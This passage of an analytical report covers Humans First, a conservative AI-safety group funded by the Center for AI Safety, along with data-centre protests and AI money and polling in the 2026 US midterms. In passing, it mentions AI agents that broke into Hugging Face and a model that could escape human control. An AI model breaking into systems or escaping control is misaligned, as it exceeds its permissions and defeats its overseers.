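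Humans First had no attendance total on the day. The five counts average about 23 people, which would mean roughly 3,300 across 142 protests. The estimate is very rough, since reporters don't choose sites at random and Steidler left after half an hour. Even if the true figure was three times as high, the day was impressive for its number of locations rather than its turnout.

### Opposition without Humans First

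Opposition to data centres doesn't depend on Kremer. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by the Arizona Daily Star, found that only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction and 14 per cent would support an AI data centre in their own community. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the opposition organic and saw little evidence of Chinese interference. It also cited a report that residents in some places had organised because of a rumour, before any company filed plans. Even The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* calls public concern "genuine" and "widespread", though it credits activist groups with much of it.

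None of this establishes that the opponents are conservatives. The best evidence that they are predates the group and mostly concerns AI in general. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republican governors and state legislators fought the moratorium on state AI laws that summer, before Zhang and Agarwal had incorporated any organization. The Dossier says that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI could fairly be considered genuine, and accuses the safety movement of having "harvested" such views.

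The Center for AI Safety paid for an organisation to represent conservative opposition that already existed. The organisation's own contribution is harder to measure. It gave scattered local campaigns a shared date and national press coverage, but the Kenilworth residents would have gone on opposing CoreWeave without it.

### From extinction to electricity bills

The group's message changed along with its leaders. In March its speakers talked about extinction, surveillance and political donations. By June its data centre website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, was mainly about secret deals with local officials. On the site, the group calls itself "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium on data centres. It lists seven risks of AI, with mass surveillance first, job loss second and existential risk last.

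This order is probably good politics. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI (cited in Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It is also much easier to protest against a proposed building nearby than a model that nobody has built yet.

But local control does little for safety. A company that published its plans, paid for its own electricity, used hardly any water and hired union labour would meet nearly all the protesters' demands, and it could still use the site to train a model that escapes human control. Resistance does slow construction, and because training frontier models takes a great many chips, it might delay them too. That works only if companies can't find another town, and with a moratorium ruled out, some town will usually agree.

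Kremer has continued to make the original case in Washington. The May letter compared powerful models with nuclear material and aircraft, which companies can't use without official controls or certification. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed the letter alongside dozens of pastors and local activists. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group published an "America First AI Policy" platform, which proposes export controls and visa restrictions. These proposals resemble Bannon's demands on China and have little to do with electricity bills.

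Allen's critique of transhumanism was one of the reasons for starting the group, but little of it remains, mainly in Kremer's religious views. Al Bayan reports that on a panel in Berkeley during the tour, Kremer rejected the idea that AI systems could acquire souls or a consciousness of their own. She thought attempts to give machines human qualities reflected a spiritual emptiness in some developers' lives.

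If she is right about consciousness, a world inherited by machines would have no one conscious in it. This is a serious argument against succession, though functionalists would reject its premise. But it has no bearing on whether AI is safe, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do so.

### What the Center for AI Safety gained and risked

The centre's loan, whose size is unknown, gained it an ally whom Republicans can't easily dismiss as a Democrat or a San Francisco intellectual. Kremer was meeting members of Congress in July, and she got more than 60 Trump supporters to sign a demand for mandatory testing, which safety researchers had wanted for years. She also kept some allies on the left. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* names Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who advocates AI safety and compared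 their coalition to the French resistance.

It is not clear that any of this has changed policy. The accord Trump signed with the companies in September is voluntary, but the letter had asked him to make testing compulsory.

If the centre still directs Humans First, the charge of astroturfing is largely correct. If it doesn't, it can't stop Kremer from campaigning for things that hurt the centre's cause, and critics will blame it for them anyway. Visa restrictions could be an example, since American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad and safety research probably does too. Kremer's past is another difficulty. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to Spaziani because they feared the national group stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights.

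The connection may also hurt conservatives who had nothing to do with it. Sacks and Schachtel can now point to a real case of safety researchers setting up a group that became a MAGA organisation, and use it to cast doubt on Republicans who came to distrust the AI companies on their own. Spitfire News recalls an earlier Politico report in which some critics on the left called the centre and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies. The groups denied this.

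Humans First could settle much of the argument about money by publishing the amount and terms of the loan and naming any other large funders. This would do the group little harm, because its opponents already assume the worst.

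## The 2026 midterm elections

Humans First's protests were too small to show how many conservatives distrust the AI companies. The election of 3 November 2026 is better evidence, since pollsters had asked about AI all year and groups on both sides of the issue had spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates. But Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the Republicans who lost held very different views on AI.

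### Republican opinion before the vote

The 2025 Pew poll found Republicans about as worried about AI as Democrats. Only about a tenth of each party felt more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*.

Gallup asked a more demanding question that year, whether the government should keep its safety and security rules for AI even if that slowed progress. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that 80 per cent of adults said it should. The figure covers adults of every party, but if about 45 per cent of them are Republicans or lean that way, more than half of that group must have agreed, even if everybody else did.

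Polls in 2026 found similar worries. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) cites a March Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and a September Marquette poll in which about two-thirds of adults called AI a bad thing for society.

Politico's poll of 2,035 adults, taken online from 11 to 14 April, had a margin of error of 2.2 points. The polling company, Public First, shares its name with one of the political groups described below. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 44 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and two-thirds backed lawmakers who would either impose strict rules or set broad principles for oversight. Those are quite different policies, and some supporters of broad principles might be content with the light national rules the industry favours.

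The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, released its own poll in March. The Daily Signal reported that the poll found 83 per cent of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81 per cent supported guardrails to protect consumers and children. The group said Republican primary voters were especially supportive. It had an interest in that result, and few people say they oppose protecting children when polled.

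These polls covered daily life, speed, rules and harm to society, but not transhumanism. Someone who tells Marquette that AI is bad for society might be thinking of transhumanism or of electricity bills. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 question about superhuman AI came closest, but it concerned whether such AI would be safe and controllable. To measure support for Hawley's or Allen's theory, a pollster would have to ask whether people would object to a safe brain implant that made its users cleverer, or to machines that eventually replaced humanity without taking anyone's job in the meantime. The existing polls show that many Republicans accept the populists' conclusion that government should restrain the companies, but not how many accept the claim about a post-human future.

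### The exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Of these voters, 65 per cent chose Democrats and 33 per cent chose Republicans.

So about 18 per cent of all voters both considered AI important and voted Republican. If Republicans won roughly 45 per cent of the vote, that was about four in ten of their supporters. The same calculation for Democrats, who won 53 per cent, gives about two-thirds. AI evidently mattered to many people who stayed with the Republican party, though it mattered to more Democrats. The figures don't show how many of the 65 per cent had switched sides after voting for Trump in 2024, the group Republican strategists would most like to know about.

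The question also doesn't measure the direction in which AI influenced voters. But NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, so most of those who considered AI important were probably worried about it.

The Cato Institute makes the best case that AI was a minor issue. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked it tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. These findings are compatible with NBC's, because a voter can consider AI a major factor without considering it the most important one. AI may also have influenced people who named another issue. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes an analyst who expected AI to be "background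 music" that amplified anxiety about the economy. For example, someone who blamed a data centre for a higher power bill could have named the cost of living as their main issue.

Cato also reports that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi, all close to the national result. Concern about AI therefore extended to three states that usually vote Republican, although voters there who called the issue important were again more likely to choose the Democrat.

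### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna jointly gave $25 million. It supports Republicans through its American Mission committee and Democrats through its Think Big committee. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cites competition with China as a reason for this approach, as some supporters of the 2025 moratorium did.

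Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First, which wants stricter rules. It also has a committee for each party, and the Republican one is called Defending Our Values. Public First's non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A populist who shares Bannon's suspicion of the companies could therefore see the contest as a quarrel between two AI developers and their investors.

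The Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, spent its money opposing candidates the industry supported. Gage names AI company employees and two teachers' unions among its donors, and quotes its goal of making the industry's money "politically toxic".

Republican voters heard very little about AI from either of the two large networks. Leading the Future had copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose 2024 advertisements focused on whatever voters already cared about. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group's advertisements would discuss the economy and immigration, even if that meant leaving AI out. Its first advertisement for a Republican praised Chris Gober of Texas as a "Trump conservative". Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and an AI-funded advertisement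 for her quoted Trump's assurance that she "will never let you down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). If the advertisements that autumn were similar, hardly anyone presented Republicans with an argument for AI safety, so the results are almost no evidence of how they respond to one.

### Why the totals and win rates differ

The published totals range from $72 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. Gage uses Transformer's tracker and gives $72.3 million, all of it in independent expenditures. These are funds spent urging voters to elect or defeat a federal candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit reports larger sums for the two networks alone, and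 its figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

A group's own total can include transfers to allies, issue advertisements and spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. Transfers are also easy to count twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had given $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Adding that $20 million to what the two committees later spent would count the same money again.

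The largest figure comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which combines AI with cryptocurrency. The two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million trying to defeat the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. If White's figure includes all of that money, AI groups spent only a small part of the $74.7 million.

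The win rates differ even more than the totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expenditures (Gage) | $27.9m, for the tech right as a whole | $44.4m, including AI populist groups |
| Total spending (NDTV Profit) | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Supported candidates who won (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| General-election races singled out by Gage | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 Democrats, 1 of 5 Republicans |

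Most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so it could win 85 per cent of its races and still lose all three on Gage's list. Its number of wins on that list would not be zero if the list included Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who held a hotly contested seat. The network also helped him, but it spent its money on him in the primary.

Supporting a candidate who would have won anyway can still help donors. NDTV Profit points out that blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and a grateful senator in a safe seat can help to block it for years. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", Hunt observed after the election. However, Donalds eventually came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose, despite the money spent on his campaign.

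The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI, according to Fortune (2026). After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million.

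### How the safety movement's Republicans fared

Of the five Republicans whom Gage lists as Public First's general-election candidates, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Singer, who had help from the safety movement's network, lost to Moskowitz, a Democrat who had help from the industry's.

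The Alliance for a Better Future also spent between $171,000 and about $1 million each to support three Republican Senate candidates, Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost. Sources disagree about the group's position on AI. Gage calls it "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, while Miller and Morris describe it as a conservative group that favours regulation.

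The group's own documents support Miller and Morris. Brad Littlejohn, who wrote WORLD's report on NatCon, explains in *Fighting for a Better Future* that the group grew out of a group chat of conservatives who fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", and their agenda included keeping minors away from AI companions. At the group's launch, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of spending millions to obtain "regulatory and legal amnesty", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. Gage's label may come from the group's description of itself as "pro-innovation", a term Transformer's tracker also uses for the industry's side. The documents establish what the group asks for but do not identify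 its funders.

If the alliance is counted as conservative, conservative safety money supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven lost. The industry did no better, as the three Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in competitive races also lost: Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Since ten of the 11 Republicans lost, whichever side had paid for their advertisements, there is no sign that a candidate's position on AI made a difference. The losses are therefore weak evidence against a strategy of working through the right.

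A fairer test would compare the Republicans Public First backed with other Republicans in similar districts. If the backed candidates lost by smaller margins, the money or the message may have helped. The published tallies count only wins and losses, which can't show whether either helped in a year when nearly every Republican in a close race was likely to lose.

The defeats still matter to the safety movement, which needs Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and has lost several of the Republicans it had tried to befriend. It might do better to spend in Republican primaries for safe seats, as Leading the Future did, because the winners would survive a bad year for the party. Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah suggests that a Republican can defy the White House over AI and still win a primary. But such seats are expensive to contest. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana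 by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman bought $877,000 of advertisements for his opponent. "I got crushed", he told the Los Angeles Times. Money alone probably doesn't explain a margin that large, but the loss will still worry candidates with few donors.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and voted against the industry in 40. Gage names Harwood, North Dakota, as the exception. This is the most impressive result for the industry's opponents, and it is easier to interpret than a vote for a senator because each measure was only about data centres.

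Cato reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results are less widespread than "ten states" implies. Some measures banned or paused construction, but others only required official approval or changed zoning rules, and someone who likes AI could support those. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry.

The tallies don't show how many Republicans voted for these restrictions either. One could estimate this by comparing the vote for each measure with the Democratic vote in the same town. Where the measure did much better, many Republicans must have supported it. Local control is a conservative principle, and even Cato, which favours data centres, argues that communities should decide whether to accept them.

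Republican politicians thought their voters were unhappy. Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* quotes an internal memo in which the committee that runs the party's Senate campaigns called data centres a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle". In June, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced an audit of technology companies' use of the electricity grid and promised to seek to repeal their tax breaks. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "Data Center David".

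Some Senate candidates went further. Rogers called for a one-year moratorium on new data centres in Michigan and wanted to "slow down development of AI" until the government could catch up. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and wanted limits on chatbots that talk to minors. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use.

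Rogers, Paxton, Husted and Abbott all lost. Their opponents could answer them easily because Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax and said that communities that oppose data centres "want to be backwards and poor". Rogers's opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, accused him of taking $20 million from data centre executives and companies. Paxton was an even less credible opponent of technology billionaires, because Elon Musk had spent $205 million in Texas trying to elect him.

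These candidates adopted the populists' practical complaints about children, electricity and corporate power, but not the theory behind them. There is no evidence that any of them campaigned against transhumanism.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won in places where they had not been competitive for decades. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Candidates backed or opposed with AI money might therefore have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

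The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million, campaigned against the AI industry's allies. Together they targeted ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The two groups' lists add up to 11 because both include Husted.

The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had backed him and that his challenger was a democratic socialist. His defeat is some evidence that the industry's support can hurt a Democrat among voters on the left, but it isn't evidence about conservatives.

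South Carolina is a better place to look for an effect on the right. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet Graham lost her Senate seat with 46.5 per cent of the vote. Two committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on her, according to press accounts. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline". Some people who had voted for Trump must have stayed at home or voted for Andrews, but they may have had other reasons. Trump had personally chosen Graham, which exposed her to complaints about him, and Andrews also campaigned on children's safety online and phone-free schools. Brad Carson of Public First made the modest claim that "being pro-data center can't help you", and he is probably correct. Showing that data centres lost Graham the seat would require evidence that she did worse where they were planned than elsewhere in the state.

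The wave also affects the exit poll. Democratic candidates talked about AI constantly in the last months of the campaign, and people often adopt the reasons their own side gives. A Democrat who was always going to vote against Trump's party might have named AI as a major factor because she had just heard about it. So the 65 to 33 split may partly reflect AI's use as a Democratic talking point, and it doesn't prove that Republicans had stopped worrying about AI since 2025, when Pew found the two parties equally worried.

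### The argument on the right since the defeat

Activists who had wanted regulation before the election saw the result as proof they were right. Brendan Steinhauser told Miller and Morris that the party should send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley and distance itself from Musk, Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Amy Kremer said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their own voters. Janet Kelly said voters expected politicians to act very quickly. All three run organisations that campaign for rules on AI, so they would probably have drawn this lesson from almost any defeat.

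The reaction of people who work with the industry is more telling. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who co-chairs a law firm's technology practice, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that the slogan about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". The tech right has cited competition with China in response to nearly every proposal for regulation, from the state laws to Hawley's bills. This argument seems to be a poor way to win votes, though it might still be a good reason for a policy.

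Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with a large online following, was angry about the technology companies' loyalties. She predicted that those that had supported Republicans would return to the "radical left", and reminded her followers that Meta and others had once banned Trump from their platforms. Her prediction has some support. Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats before the election, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader. Loomer's complaint is about which party the companies help, so, unlike Kremer's, it would disappear if they stayed loyal.

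Republicans also have a strong reason to keep the alliance. Miller and Morris report that committees and groups funding the party's campaigns received more than $600 million from technology donors. Sam Geduldig, a Republican lobbyist, told The Straits Times that money is "the most over-rated thing in politics", but the party may be reluctant to give up these donors when it has just lost both houses.

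Republican voters who now favour AI regulation might turn against it if they come to associate it with Democrats, as has happened with other issues. That could make the populists' position within their party more difficult. The Democratic analyst David Shor told a conference in Denver that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties support regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). At the same meeting, Rob Flaherty of Tomorrow Together said voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to make halting advanced AI development a top priority.

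A Republican presidential candidate could prevent that by taking up the cause. Ron DeSantis, whom many expect to run in 2028, has the clearest claim to it. He proposed limits on data centres and a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI" that would protect users' privacy. The Associated Press calls him the most notable Republican to have distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. A senior executive at a large public company, who is preparing for this possibility, told Miller and Morris that voters might turn on the Democrats within two years and open the way for DeSantis or Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

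Hawley would have little to explain in such a contest, because he had introduced his bills on testing, liability and jobs long before the defeat, but he found few Republican partners for them. Vice President JD Vance would have more to explain. In March 2025 he told a conference of technology investors that he belonged to both the populists and the techno-optimists, a position that was easier to hold while the two wings were winning elections together. He also serves a president who opposes most regulation of AI, so he could hardly campaign against the companies without criticising his own administration.

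Others still hope to change Trump's mind. In an opinion piece that autumn, Kelly compared AI to the American space programme, which she said succeeded because it did not ignore failures or bury itself in "studies and permits". She wrote that Trump knew the country could get the best out of AI while protecting its children, security and economy.
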